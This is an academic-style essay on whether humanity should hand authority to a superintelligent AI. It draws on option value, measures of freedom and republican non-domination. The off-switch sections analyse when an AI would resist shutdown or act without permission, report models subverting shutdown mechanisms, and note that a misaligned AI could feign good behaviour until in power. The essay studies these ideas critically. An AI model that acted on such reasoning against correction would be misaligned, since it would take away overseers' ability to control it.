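The value of 9.5 depends on the ruler wanting what is good for people, and its knowledge does not guarantee this, according to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. Let b be the probability that the ruler has bad goals, and suppose that people then get 0. Letting it rule is worth 9.5(1 − b), which is less than 8 once b exceeds about 16%. Perfect knowledge would raise this threshold only to 20%. If a ruler with bad goals were merely indifferent to people and chose between X and Y at random, the threshold with the original 95% accuracy would be a third.

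People cannot easily estimate b by watching the AI before a handover. An AI with bad goals would have a reason to behave well until it was in power, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals than the same behaviour from someone with nothing to gain by it. Estimating b is part of comparing free and controlled futures, but any b above zero gives human authority some value as insurance.

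### Irreversible choices

This insurance is worth more if a handover is permanent. In 1974, Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied whether to develop a wilderness when the benefits of preserving it were uncertain and development could not be undone. They showed that even a risk-neutral decision-maker should place extra value on preservation if she may learn more later. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year. The OECD, in its account of cost-benefit analysis, describes this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the commitment is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more.

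A handover might have all of these features. Suppose there are two generations, each of which gets 8 points if people govern themselves, 9.5 under a ruler with good goals and 0 under a ruler with bad ones. The ruler has good goals with probability 0.9, and a handover is permanent. Handing over at once has an expected value of 2 × 0.9 × 9.5 = 17.1, compared with 16 for never handing over. But suppose the first generation can keep authority and learn the ruler's goals, so that the second hands over only if they are good. The expected value is then 8 + 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 8 = 17.35. Compared with handing over at once, waiting loses 0.55 points in the first generation, but the information adds 0.8 points in the second, which is the quasi-option value.

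Waiting is better in the example only because a handover is permanent and another generation of research could reveal something about the ruler's goals. If people could take authority back, they would do best to hand over immediately and reverse the decision if the ruler proved bad, for a total of 17.9. If the research would reveal nothing, delay would lower the total by 0.55 points.

Staying free can also have irreversible consequences, because people might go extinct while they wait. If a handover would remove that danger and there are only two generations, an extinction risk of about 1.4% during the first cancels the advantage of waiting. With eleven generations, ten later generations benefit from what the first one learns, so the risk would have to be about 7.3%. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports delay only when people can learn something during the delay and are reasonably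 likely to survive it.

The original results of Arrow, Fisher and Henry cover all-or-nothing decisions and cases in which benefits rise in proportion to the amount invested. Partial handovers, in which people give an AI authority over some matters or for a limited time, are harder to analyse. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* presents results suggesting that uncertainty favours flexibility more widely than economists had recognized. But uncertainty may not favour flexibility when people strongly prefer steady consumption over time.

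### Learning by choosing

People can learn which option is right by waiting for information. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that they also learn by making choices. He thought that people develop judgement, perception and even moral preference only by using them, just as they develop muscles. Someone who merely follows custom gets no practice in discerning what is best. Mill also wanted society to permit "experiments of living", because people discover which ways of life are worthwhile partly by watching others try them.

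Mill's argument casts doubt on both the 80% and the 95% in the example. People's accuracy may rise above 80% if they keep governing themselves and fall below it if they stop, which would leave them less able than they are now to take over from a failed ruler. The ruler's accuracy may also depend on human freedom, because some facts about what people value may not exist until they have tried the alternatives. A ruler that never let anyone try Y would have less evidence about whether Y was right.

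But a well-informed singleton could leave people free to run their own lives and experiment with different communities, while keeping the final say for itself. It would then have the evidence Mill expected from such experiments, and people would get most of the practice in making decisions. Mill's argument from learning is therefore stronger against a ruler that manages everything than against one that rarely intervenes. It still counts against the latter if people need practice in making the largest decisions, such as how to use a dangerous technology, because a singleton would reserve those for itself.

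### The off-switch game

An AI that wanted to serve people would face the same calculation when deciding when to let them overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this decision as a game between a human and a robot. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It aims to maximize value to the human but is uncertain about U. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

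Acting at once has an expected value of E[U]. A rational human lets the robot proceed only if U is at least 0, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. This has the same form as Kreps's formula, with the action and shutdown as the menu and the possible values of U as the hidden states. The robot's gain from waiting is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

A robot that expects a rational human to stop it only when stopping is best has no reason to disable its off switch. Its expected gain from letting the human decide is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot thinks its planned action might be good but might also be bad.

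*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from Stuart Russell in which a robot, Rob, can book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking has an expected value of 10. If he asks first, she agrees with probability 0.6, and the hotel is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Rob instead thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Asking is still better, but the gain has shrunk from 8 points to 0.5. It falls to zero as Rob becomes certain of what Alice wants.

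With an imperfect human, the gain can fall below zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the case of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and the toddler cannot judge whether something is wrong, so giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain is

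Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C).

π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and its slope π′(U) measures how strongly her decision responds to the action's real value. P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her responding to the action's real value, and the second is the loss that would result if she overruled the robot at random. The robot does better by deferring when it is unsure and the human is discerning. Compared with a superintelligence, adults might be no more discerning than a toddler, which would weaken the case for deferring to them.

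Designers cannot avoid this by making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. They also pointed out that their robot can learn about U only from the human. A robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself.

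### Later results

A small chance of human error can be enough to make an AI stop deferring. Neth returns to Rob, the robot that thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and supposes that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, which is worse than booking at once if ε is above about 1.2%. The more confident Rob is, the smaller the error needed. Rob would still gain, or at least lose nothing, by hearing Alice's answer if he could then decide for himself, but deferring means he has to do what she says. Neth considers a failure to defer most worrying when the action is irreversible, as when an AI carries out a plan to stop climate change that permanently turns the sky orange. Ignoring people may be the right decision by their own standards if the AI's initial beliefs are reasonable, but the same reasoning could lead to disaster if those beliefs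 are strange. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a related point that Ryan Carey made in 2018: an AI with mistaken initial beliefs about people's values or rationality may resist correction even within the framework that was meant to prevent this.

Whether a robot accepts human supervision also depends on how it models human error. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) models the problem as a game of incomplete information in which chance determines the value of the robot's action and only the human learns it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, criticize that version for treating an irrational human as someone who minimizes her own utility. In their model, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, and the robot learns from their choices. They prove that the robot will stay under these people's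 supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about their utility, which a system that makes a single best prediction does not do.

If an AI's trainers force a person to choose between two options she cannot compare, she may pick one today and the other tomorrow. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that she will then look irrational to the AI, which gives it less reason to defer to her. They propose dropping the completeness axiom and letting people answer that the options are incomparable. Otherwise, if someone finds freedom and welfare incomparable, the AI might treat her hesitation as evidence that she should not be in charge.

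All these models assume an AI that already aims to maximize human utility, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes building one as a difficult open problem. Benavoli and colleagues discuss experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The off-switch game explains when a well-meaning AI should defer, so it cannot reassure people who doubt that the AI is well-meaning.

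The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption and gives an example in which even a perfectly rational user is better off if the AI sometimes acts without her permission. The AI has code for deleting the user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the code is for. The four combinations are equally likely. Running 1.0 code is worth 3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, while running 2.0 code is worth −5 and 5. If the AI always asks, the user does best to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the expected value is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the AI runs 1.0 code without asking and asks only about 2.0 code, the expected value is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

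Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the AI observes everything relevant that the human observes, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI never defers. If the human instead observes everything relevant that the AI observes, there is an optimal arrangement in which the AI always defers. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less, so better-informed citizens would not necessarily keep more control.

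Their results on communication are more favourable to human authority. If the AI can tell people everything it has observed, rational people can make every decision themselves without any loss. In the example of X and Y, if the ruler that is right 95% of the time were only an adviser, people who followed its advice would still get 9.5, and they could dismiss it if its goals turned out to be bad. The case for a ruler over an adviser therefore depends on people being unable to understand the advice, unwilling to follow it or too slow to act on it.

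## Counting options as good in themselves

People sometimes value having a choice even when it makes no difference to what they get. In Sen's example, two people go hungry, one because she has no food and the other because she is fasting for religious reasons. Sen thinks the second is better off overall because she could have eaten, as *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2019) reports. Option value cannot explain this, since the fasting person already knows what she wants. If Sen is right, having more options is good in itself, and this value belongs in the freedom weight λ rather than in the welfare figures.

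So far, each future has either received λ or not. But some menus seem to give people more freedom than others, and to credit menus in proportion, we need a way to measure the freedom they give.

### The Pattanaik–Xu theorem

The simplest measure is the number of options. The economists Pattanaik and Xu (1990) derived it from three axioms in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*. They assumed that the relation "gives at least as much freedom as" is transitive and that every menu gives at least as much freedom as itself. Their axioms, in words, are:

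- **No choice:** all menus with only one option give the same amount of freedom.
- **Some choice:** a menu with two options gives more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it again, does not change which gives more freedom.

This axiom is about menus and is separate from the independence axiom of expected utility theory.

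Only one ranking satisfies all three axioms. Under it, menu A gives at least as much freedom as menu B exactly when A has at least as many options as B.

The proof first shows that menus of the same size give equal freedom. Take four options a, b, c and d. By the no-choice axiom {a} ∼ {c}, and adding b to both gives {a, b} ∼ {b, c}. Similarly {b} ∼ {d}, and adding c to both gives {b, c} ∼ {c, d}. By transitivity, {a, b} ∼ {c, d}. Swapping one option at a time proves the same for larger menus. Next, {a, b} gives more freedom than {a}, so by independence {a, b, c} gives more than {a, c}, and therefore more than any other menu of two. Repeating this step shows that any menu gives more freedom than a menu with one fewer option. Pattanaik and Xu did not have to assume that people can compare every pair of menus, because this follows from the axioms.

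Foster weakened the axioms to see which matters most. If adding a second option only has to leave a menu no worse, one more ranking becomes possible, in which all menus tie. If independence also applies only to adding options and not to removing them, one may count options up to some limit, such as three, and ignore any beyond that. Foster concludes that the no-choice axiom matters most. It makes all options interchangeable, which leaves little to measure except their number.

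### Bad options and near-duplicates

Pattanaik and Xu themselves called counting "naive" and took their theorem as a reason to revise the axioms. Sen objected to the no-choice axiom with an example in which he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk normally. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2004) quotes his view that it would be "absurd" to call him equally free in both cases. Sen also rejected the some-choice axiom, because someone who can already walk home gains no freedom worth having from being allowed to hop.

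Gustafsson defends the no-choice axiom against a similar example, which compares being ordered to read *Cymbeline*, which you would have chosen anyway, with being ordered to read a film star's memoirs. Sen thinks the second order leaves you less free. Gustafsson replies that you have no choice in either case, so neither order gives you more freedom of choice than the other, and that Sen must mean a broader freedom to lead the life one would choose. The reply is convincing if welfare has its own term in the utility function, because that term already includes how much better it is for you to read *Cymbeline*.

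It is harder to defend the claim that bad options are good in themselves. Gustafsson imagines an employer who tells a worker that she may keep her salary or take any lower one, which gives her hundreds of new options. Thomas Hurka argues that options like these have value, because a person who chooses one of ten options also rejects nine and is responsible for each rejection. Gustafsson finds it implausible that the worker gains anything valuable by turning down hundreds of pay cuts.

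Near-duplicates are a problem for independence. By the no-choice axiom, someone who can only take a red bus to work has as much freedom as someone who can only take the train. If both can now also take a blue bus, independence implies that they are still equally free, even though one has two buses of different colours and the other has a bus and a train. Pattanaik and Xu proposed a different rule in 2000, which is summarized in *Freedom of Opportunity* (Ryan 2012). Their rule sorts a menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to each other, and counts the groups. The two buses then count as one option, but somebody has to decide which options are similar.

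### Options that a reasonable person might want

In 1982, Peter Jones and Robert Sugden called an option significant if a reasonable person in the chooser's position might prefer it to everything else on the menu. On their proposal, adding an option increases freedom if the option is significant and otherwise makes no difference. Permission to hop home therefore adds nothing to the freedom of someone who can already walk home, assuming that no reasonable person would rather hop.

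They then showed that these two principles conflict with the no-choice axiom. In their example, a prison stops locking its cells at night, but guards will shoot any prisoner who leaves. Staying in the cell is a significant addition to {be shot}, so {stay, be shot} gives more freedom than {be shot}. Being shot is an insignificant addition to {stay}, so {stay, be shot} gives the same freedom as {stay}. Therefore {stay} gives more freedom than {be shot}, although neither menu offers a choice.

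Pattanaik and Xu (1998) avoided the contradiction by counting the options that are best on the menu according to at least one reasonable preference. All three of the prisoner's menus then score 1. But adding a good option can now lower the measure of freedom. Suppose reasonable people disagree about whether to buy insurance or go without, so that {buy, skip} scores 2. If free insurance is added and every reasonable person prefers it to both, the score falls to 1.

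Pattanaik and Xu also considered a rule that ignores an option if every reasonable person would find something better on the other menu. When we compare {free insurance} with {buy, skip}, the first scores 1 and the second 0, so a single excellent option counts as more freedom under this rule than a real choice between two worse ones.

Gustafsson uses the insurance example to argue that freedom of choice has no intrinsic value. He thinks that if it did, adding options could never reduce that value, and adding options that no rational person would choose could not increase it. In terms of freedom, the menu {buy, skip, free insurance} would then be exactly as valuable as {free insurance}. It would also be at least as valuable as {buy, skip}, which is more valuable than {buy} because rational people can disagree about whether to buy. So {free insurance} would be more valuable than {buy}, although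 neither menu offers any choice.

Jones and Sugden respond to their own paradox by distinguishing two values. One is opportunity, which is how well a menu serves the preferences people might have, and the other is making significant choices. Free insurance increases opportunity but leaves less to decide. Gustafsson answers that the contradiction returns once we combine the two into one overall value. But anyone who accepts the distinction would expect the overall value to break one of his conditions, because each of the two values breaks one. Opportunity can differ between two menus that each have a single option, and adding an option can reduce the scope for significant choice.

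Gustafsson points out that, under this distinction, offering people free insurance can make things worse, which is a strange conclusion for a liberal. Suppose the insurance is only slightly better than what each person would otherwise have chosen, so that welfare rises from 10 to 10.1 while the number of options worth choosing falls from 2 to 1. If each of those options is worth one point, the total falls from 12 to 11.1.

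### Diversity

Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe (2002) proposed measuring the diversity of a menu by the attributes of its options. Each attribute has a weight, and the menu's diversity is the sum of the weights of all the attributes that at least one option has. A second bus adds no diversity unless it has a relevant attribute that the first one lacks.

Under this measure, adding an option never reduces the score. If safety and low cost are the relevant attributes and each has a weight of 1, {buy} scores 1 and {buy, skip} scores 2. Adding free insurance leaves the score at 2. The set {free insurance} also scores 2, although it offers no choice, because that one option has both attributes. So the measure describes the range of good things within reach, which can be wide even when a person has no decision to make.

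It also depends on which attributes are relevant. Gustafsson excludes bad ones such as poverty, because otherwise the worker's pay cuts would make her menu more diverse. In 1993, Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert instead treated options as points in space and said that a new option extends the range only if it lies outside the area the others span. On her measure, if people may work 20 or 40 hours a week, letting them work 30 adds nothing to the range, even if most of them want that.

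### Carter's measure of overall freedom

The philosopher Ian Carter wants a measure of freedom that does not depend on anybody's values. According to *Grounding Equal Freedom*, a 2021 interview with him, nobody before him had devoted a whole book to what follows from treating freedom as a matter of degree, as he did in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). Carter argues that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that being free is worth something beyond the value of being free to do particular things. If he is right, it makes sense to ask how free a person is overall, and to care about the answer.

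Carter counts combinations of actions that a person could perform together. Suppose Ann and Ben may each criticize the government or travel abroad, but Ben would lose his passport if he criticized the government. Ann has four combinations open to her (neither action, only criticism, only travel, or both), while Ben has only the first three. A list of single actions would miss this difference. Carter measures freedom as the share of combinations that nobody prevents, so Ann scores 1 and Ben scores 0.75. He measures actions by their physical extent in space and time to avoid weighing them by importance.

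Charles Taylor had raised a problem for such measures in 1979. He noted that communist Albania banned religion but had few traffic lights. London's traffic lights probably stopped more acts each day than Albania's ban did, but hardly anyone would conclude that Albanians were freer. People on both sides of the debate agree that more diverse freedoms make a person freer, all else equal. *Ian Carter's non-evaluative theory of freedom and diversity*, a critique, explains that diversity seems to depend on which differences are significant, and therefore on values. Carter thinks his empirical measure can still account for diversity.

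Measures based on values have a political drawback, because officials who decide which options are important favour some citizens' views of the good life over others'. Garnett (2016), in *Value neutrality and the ranking of opportunity sets*, therefore argues that liberals should keep a pure count of options as one component of the ranking. He defends this against the objection that liberals value the variety of a set of liberties, not its size.

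Part of freedom's non-specific value is the option value that Kreps's theorem describes. That part belongs in the welfare figures, so only the rest can count towards λ.

### When more choice is worse

In *Is More Choice Better than Less?* (1982), Gerald Dworkin argued that extra options can harm the person who gets them. Choosing takes time, effort and information. A person also becomes responsible for things that used to just happen to her, and others may press her to choose as they wish. Once a couple can test a fetus for a genetic disease, for example, people may blame them for not testing. Similarly, Sen argued in 1992 that a new option may be a burden if it is morally required and involves great sacrifice.

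Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, argues in *Harmful Options* (2008) that extra options can hurt people. An ideally rational agent would lose nothing by ignoring a worse option, but people use up willpower resisting temptation and sometimes give in. Yudkowsky suggests that a video game would be less fun if an easy way through were always visible, even for players who never took it. He also imagines a devil who makes someone miserable just by offering her options that she always refuses.

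These examples show that a larger menu can be worse overall. They don't show that λ is zero, because the harm could be a loss of welfare that outweighs a gain in freedom. In Yudkowsky's video game, the player may be freer but have less fun. Dworkin's conclusion is a greater challenge to counting. He thought that being recognized as a creature capable of making choices has intrinsic value, but that the choices themselves do not. This recognition need not increase with the number of options a person has.

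### From a ranking to a utility function

The simplest way to make utility depend on how much freedom people have is U = W + λF, where W is welfare, F is the amount of freedom, and λ is the weight given to freedom. The earlier examples are a special case in which F is 1 if people survive and are free, and 0 otherwise. Using other values of F requires a numerical scale for freedom, a reason to add freedom to welfare, and a way to combine the freedom of different people.

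A ranking of menus does not determine the scale of F. The number of options and its logarithm rank all menus in the same order, but they can rank gambles differently. Suppose people could have 200 options for certain, or an even chance of 10 or 1,000. If F is the number of options, the gamble is better, with an expected value of 505. If F is the logarithm to base 10, the certainty is better, because it is worth about 2.3 and the gamble is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. The logarithm seems more plausible, because it makes a second option worth far more than a thousand-and-first. People can also set the scale as von Neumann and Morgenstern did for utility, by asking which gambles between menus they would accept when welfare is the same.

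Information theory offers another scale. Rehn (2021), in *Free Will Belief as a Consequence of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turns the values an agent assigns to its possible actions into probabilities P(aᵢ), with higher probabilities for better actions. He then defines its freedom as the entropy

H = −Σᵢ P(aᵢ) log₂ P(aᵢ),

measured in bits. If a friend asks you to raise your arm and nothing depends on it, the two actions are equally good and H is 1 bit. If someone will push you off a cliff unless you raise it, raising your arm might have a probability of 99%, and H is about 0.1. Rehn proposed this as an account of what people mean by freedom. As something to maximize it would have odd results, because making the best option worse can increase H. Rehn himself notes that a choice between plague and cholera scores high.

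If we add W and λF, we assume that an increase in freedom is worth the same however well people's lives are going. Suppose one coin toss leads either to high welfare with much freedom or to low welfare with little freedom, while another leads either to high welfare with little freedom or to low welfare with much freedom. Under the formula, both have the same expected utility, whatever λ is. But a person might prefer the second toss because it rules out being both badly off and unfree, or the first because she thinks starving people get little from their freedom. Either preference is compatible with expected utility theory, but requires a utility function in which the value of freedom varies with welfare.

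Bhaskar Dutta and Arunava Sen axiomatized a ranking of a similar form. They gave each menu a score of λ₁q + λ₂n, where n is the number of options on the menu and q is the number of conceivable options no better than its best one. Adding the same option to two menus can reverse their order under such a formula, as Foster shows with equal weights. Suppose menu A has q = 7 and n = 3, and menu B has q = 5 and n = 4. With weights of ½, A scores 5 and B scores 4.5. If both gain an option that raises q to 8, A scores 6 and B scores 6.5. This reversal is reasonable because the menus' best options are now equally good, so only the number of options matters.

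People's freedom also has to be combined into a single number. A plain sum ignores distribution. If one person has 91 options and nine people have one each, the total is 100, the same as when all ten have 10 each. Adding the base-10 logarithms of the option counts instead gives about 2 and 10, so the equal distribution scores much higher. Any sum also increases with population, so a crowded future could score higher than a sparsely populated one in which each person is freer. Carter warns in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Freedom* that comparing one person's freedom with another's becomes very difficult if degrees of freedom depend on values, because people may value the same options differently.

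### A generous singleton

A singleton could offer each person far more options than a free society does. It might cure diseases, end poverty, and build new kinds of communities for people to choose among. If we measure freedom by counting options, its subjects could then be freer than people who govern themselves.

Suppose F is 1 if people are free and flourishing, 0.5 if they are free but their society is mediocre, and 0 after extinction or under botched control. Let c be the value of F under well-run control. In the running example, Keep scores 75 + 0.75λ and Hand over scores 81 + 0.9cλ. If c is 0.5, Keep scores higher once λ is above 20. If c is more than about 0.83, Hand over scores higher for every positive λ. If the singleton offers more than the best free society, so that c is 1.2, Hand over's lead grows as λ rises, and the people who value freedom most have the strongest reason to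 give up their authority.

One response is to measure what a ruler forbids as well as what it allows. Martin van Hees distinguished the options that are technically feasible for a person from those that other people also permit. His three rules rank situations by the number of permitted options, by how few feasible options are forbidden, or by the share of feasible options that are permitted. Van Hees had constraints imposed by people in mind, so we have to extend his rules to an AI's prohibitions. The following numbers are invented.

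| Society | Feasible | Permitted | Forbidden | Share permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free society | 100 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Strict singleton | 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 60% |
| Lenient singleton | 1,000 | 995 | 5 | 99.5% |

The strict singleton beats the free society only on the number of permitted options, but the lenient singleton beats it on all three measures. These rules therefore penalize a singleton for being restrictive, not for being in charge.

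People may also care where their options come from, which a count of options doesn't measure. In his essay *Free to Optimize*, Yudkowsky mentions a claim that animals, other things being equal, would rather reward themselves than have a caretaker reward them, though he warns that the result may be bogus.

Counting each person's options also leaves out what people can only do together. In a free society of ten billion, no single person can change the constitution, so losing this power in a handover would not reduce anyone's individual count. Kaushik Basu identified the general difficulty that when an outcome depends on several people's actions, it is unclear which outcomes any one of them can choose. We could count humanity's options as a group instead. Dismissing the ruler would then be one option, and a singleton could make up for removing it by adding two others, such as settling another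 planet and reviving an extinct species. Giving the power to dismiss the ruler much more weight would prevent this, but we would have to justify that weight by something other than the number of options people have.

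## Living under a ruler who never interferes

Counting options gives no special weight to the power to dismiss a ruler. The republican theory of freedom does, because it defines freedom by who has power over whom. The theory belongs to a tradition that goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to any modern party. On this theory, one agent dominates another if it can interfere in the other's life at will, even if it never does, and domination is a loss of freedom. A Roman slave whose indulgent master let him do as he liked all day was still dominated, because the master could interfere at any time. People under a kind superintelligence might be in the same position.

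### Freedom as non-domination

Philip Pettit, a philosopher who helped revive the theory, set out three conditions for domination in *Republicanism* (1997). One agent dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, can do so on an arbitrary basis, and would thereby affect choices the other is in a position to make.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent interferes with a choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The power to interfere is arbitrary if nothing checks it, even if the master who holds it has excellent judgement. The choices that matter most are the basic liberties, the choices people need in order to flourish in their society, such as where to live and whom to associate with. In Pettit's example, an employer could fire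 a worker for speaking for or against the government. Even if the employer lets her say what she likes at election time, she speaks only with the employer's permission.

Laws interfere with people too, but Pettit thinks they need not dominate them. He argued in 1997 that interference is not arbitrary if the people affected can effectively contest it when it doesn't reflect their interests or ideas. A citizen may therefore be free even though she is taxed, if she can challenge the tax in court, in the press and at the next election. The slave of an idle master is still unfree, even if nobody interferes with him.

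Under Pettit's "eyeball test", people have enough protection to be free, even if it is not absolute, when they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be fearful or deferential because of anyone's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such reasons, not on how they feel. Pettit holds that someone who learns only afterwards that another person had power over her was not fully free at the time.

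### Sparrow's argument about friendly AI

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. The philosopher Robert Sparrow took up this remark in *Friendly AI will still be our master* (2023). Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to build a "friendly" AI, one that reliably cares about human interests. Sparrow argues that people living under such an AI would still not be free. Like a pet with the run of the house, they could do as they liked only while their owner allowed it. The AI could interfere in any human choice, and only its own will would hold it back, so it would meet Pettit's conditions for domination.

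Sparrow argues that a friendly AI's power would be arbitrary even if it interfered only in people's interests, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", which means that rulers have to justify their decisions in terms people accept, and that people can check rulers who fail to do so, in the last resort by overthrowing them. An AI could justify its decisions by consulting everyone and carrying out what they decided, as an executive does for a legislature. But people could not check it, because it could outwit any attempt to limit its power.

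Sparrow takes this last premise, that people could not restrain a superintelligence, from his opponents, and calls it an article of faith in writing on superintelligence. His argument does not apply if people could restrain one, but such an AI would not be a singleton.

A harder case is an AI that will certainly never want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this stretches republican intuitions to their limits, but he still thinks that people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it unable to want to. He doubts that humans could impose such a design on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether the result would count as an agent. Making its motives permanent would also be dangerous, because its idea of people's interests might differ from their own.

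If a perfectly good character would not protect freedom, it is hard to see why a fixed design would. "If it wanted to harm people, it could" seems as true of an AI that cannot want to harm them as of one that never will want to. Sparrow might answer that the designers would limit the AI from outside, as a constitution limits a government. But a constitution limits a government because people keep enforcing it, and they could neither enforce nor amend the design of a superintelligence already in power. A consistent republican may have to conclude that even an AI that cannot want to harm people would dominate them.

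Sparrow also applies the eyeball test, arguing that people would have good reason to pander to an AI on which everything depended, much as cats and dogs please their owners to get food. He adds that people would find it harder to make plans while worrying how the AI would react. He concludes that concern for freedom is a strong reason to halt research that might lead to superintelligence. But he does not deny that people should agree to become an AI's pets in some circumstances, so his position is compatible with a large but finite freedom weight λ. He does not say how large λ should be.

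### Probability or possibility

Ian Carter measures freedom by the combinations of actions open to a person. He and the philosopher Matthew Kramer think republicans misdescribe what is wrong with having a master. On their view, possible interference reduces a person's freedom in proportion to how likely the interference would be if she tried to act.

Pettit objects that on Carter and Kramer's view, people could make themselves free by flattering the powerful. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, explains Kramer's answer with the case of Barry, a bully who stops Ernest from eating an apple until Ernest has grovelled. Grovelling does not give Ernest a new freedom, because he was always free to grovel and then eat the apple. But he cannot eat the apple without grovelling, which makes him less free than someone with no bully to please. So Carter and Kramer can explain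 why people who have to flatter a master are less free, even if the master never interferes.

In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) disagree with Pettit about a master who would almost certainly never interfere, however the slave behaved. They accept that such a slave could be virtually as free as anyone else, but only if the master is also extremely unlikely to sell her, give her away, or die without having arranged her release. They call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", and for human masters it is. A reliable singleton would come much closer to meeting these conditions, because it might never die and would have no rival to sell anyone to.

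In ordinary politics, the disagreement may make little practical difference. Moen argues that the laws people need to pass the eyeball test are practically indistinguishable from the laws that make interference unlikely. Kramer thinks the best way to make oppression unlikely is usually to stop anyone from accumulating the power to oppress. Under a singleton, however, interference could be very unlikely even though people could not protect themselves.

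Pettit replies by distinguishing power that somebody already has from power that somebody might acquire. In both cases, people have reason to worry in proportion to the probability of interference. But when somebody already has the power, the people subject to it have a further complaint, however unlikely its holder is to use it. The philosopher Goldwater explains that, for Pettit, slavery and unfreedom are connected by definition, because a slave lacks the status of a free person. For Carter and Kramer, the connection is empirical and depends on how masters tend to behave.

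The dispute is about whether dependence on another's will is bad in itself. Suppose freeing the slave of a perfectly reliable master would change nothing in her daily life, her feelings or her prospects. On Pettit's view, freeing her would still be worth some sacrifice, while on Carter and Kramer's it would be pointless. The example is hard to judge fairly because no real slave was ever this safe, and people may react to the dangers of real slavery even when they try to set them aside.

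In *Freedom as independence*, List and Valentini (2016) defend a position between the republican and liberal views. They agree with republicans that freedom requires a robust absence of constraints, not just a low probability of them, and with liberals that even justified constraints reduce freedom. They hold that to be free to do something, a person must face no constraint in a range of "nearby" possible worlds, situations that differ only slightly from the actual one.

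Carter and Shnayderman object that nobody would be free to do anything if interference in a close possible world were enough to make a person unfree. They imagine Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. She is very unlikely to do it, but it depends only on her decision, so a world in which she does it is close to ours. Mark would therefore be as unfree as a slave. Pettit can avoid this result because Mark's wife could not stab him with impunity. A singleton could interfere with impunity, so Pettit's answer does not help to defend rule by a singleton.

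The emphasis on possibility also hides differences in risk. List and Valentini give the example of Joe, an insurance worker in rural South Dakota who is subject to the US Patriot Act. Carter and Shnayderman compare him with Musa, a devout Muslim student from Pakistan who studies nuclear physics in the United States. The government is much more likely to use its powers against Musa, but on List and Valentini's view the Act reduces both men's freedom equally. A measure that treated all singletons alike would have the same fault, because people have more to fear from an unreliable singleton than from a reliable one. Pettit avoids this fault by counting the probability of interference as a separate concern.

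### Whether human governments also dominate

If unchecked power is enough for domination, self-government may not prevent it. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, argues that people can be free from domination by their government only if they have the power to resist it, but that a people with that much power could also dominate any individual. In a similar 2023 argument, which Pettit discusses, Niko Kolodny claimed that domination is inescapable because, for any person, some group of others could overpower her if they joined forces.

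Pettit answers that a group dominates someone only if it can act as a group and knows that it can interfere. People who might join forces but have not are only a possible source of domination. He also denies that citizens who control a government could use that same power against an individual. They act together only by following existing plans, such as voting in elections and challenging officials in court. Similarly, drivers can avoid collisions together by following the rules of the road, but they have no shared plan for attacking cyclists.

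This answer may be too optimistic about human societies. Moen points out that legal protection depends on the wills of officials, and that the social norms keeping officials honest can change. But a singleton would be one agent, able to make any plan it liked and aware of its own power, so no part of Pettit's defence of democracy would apply to it.

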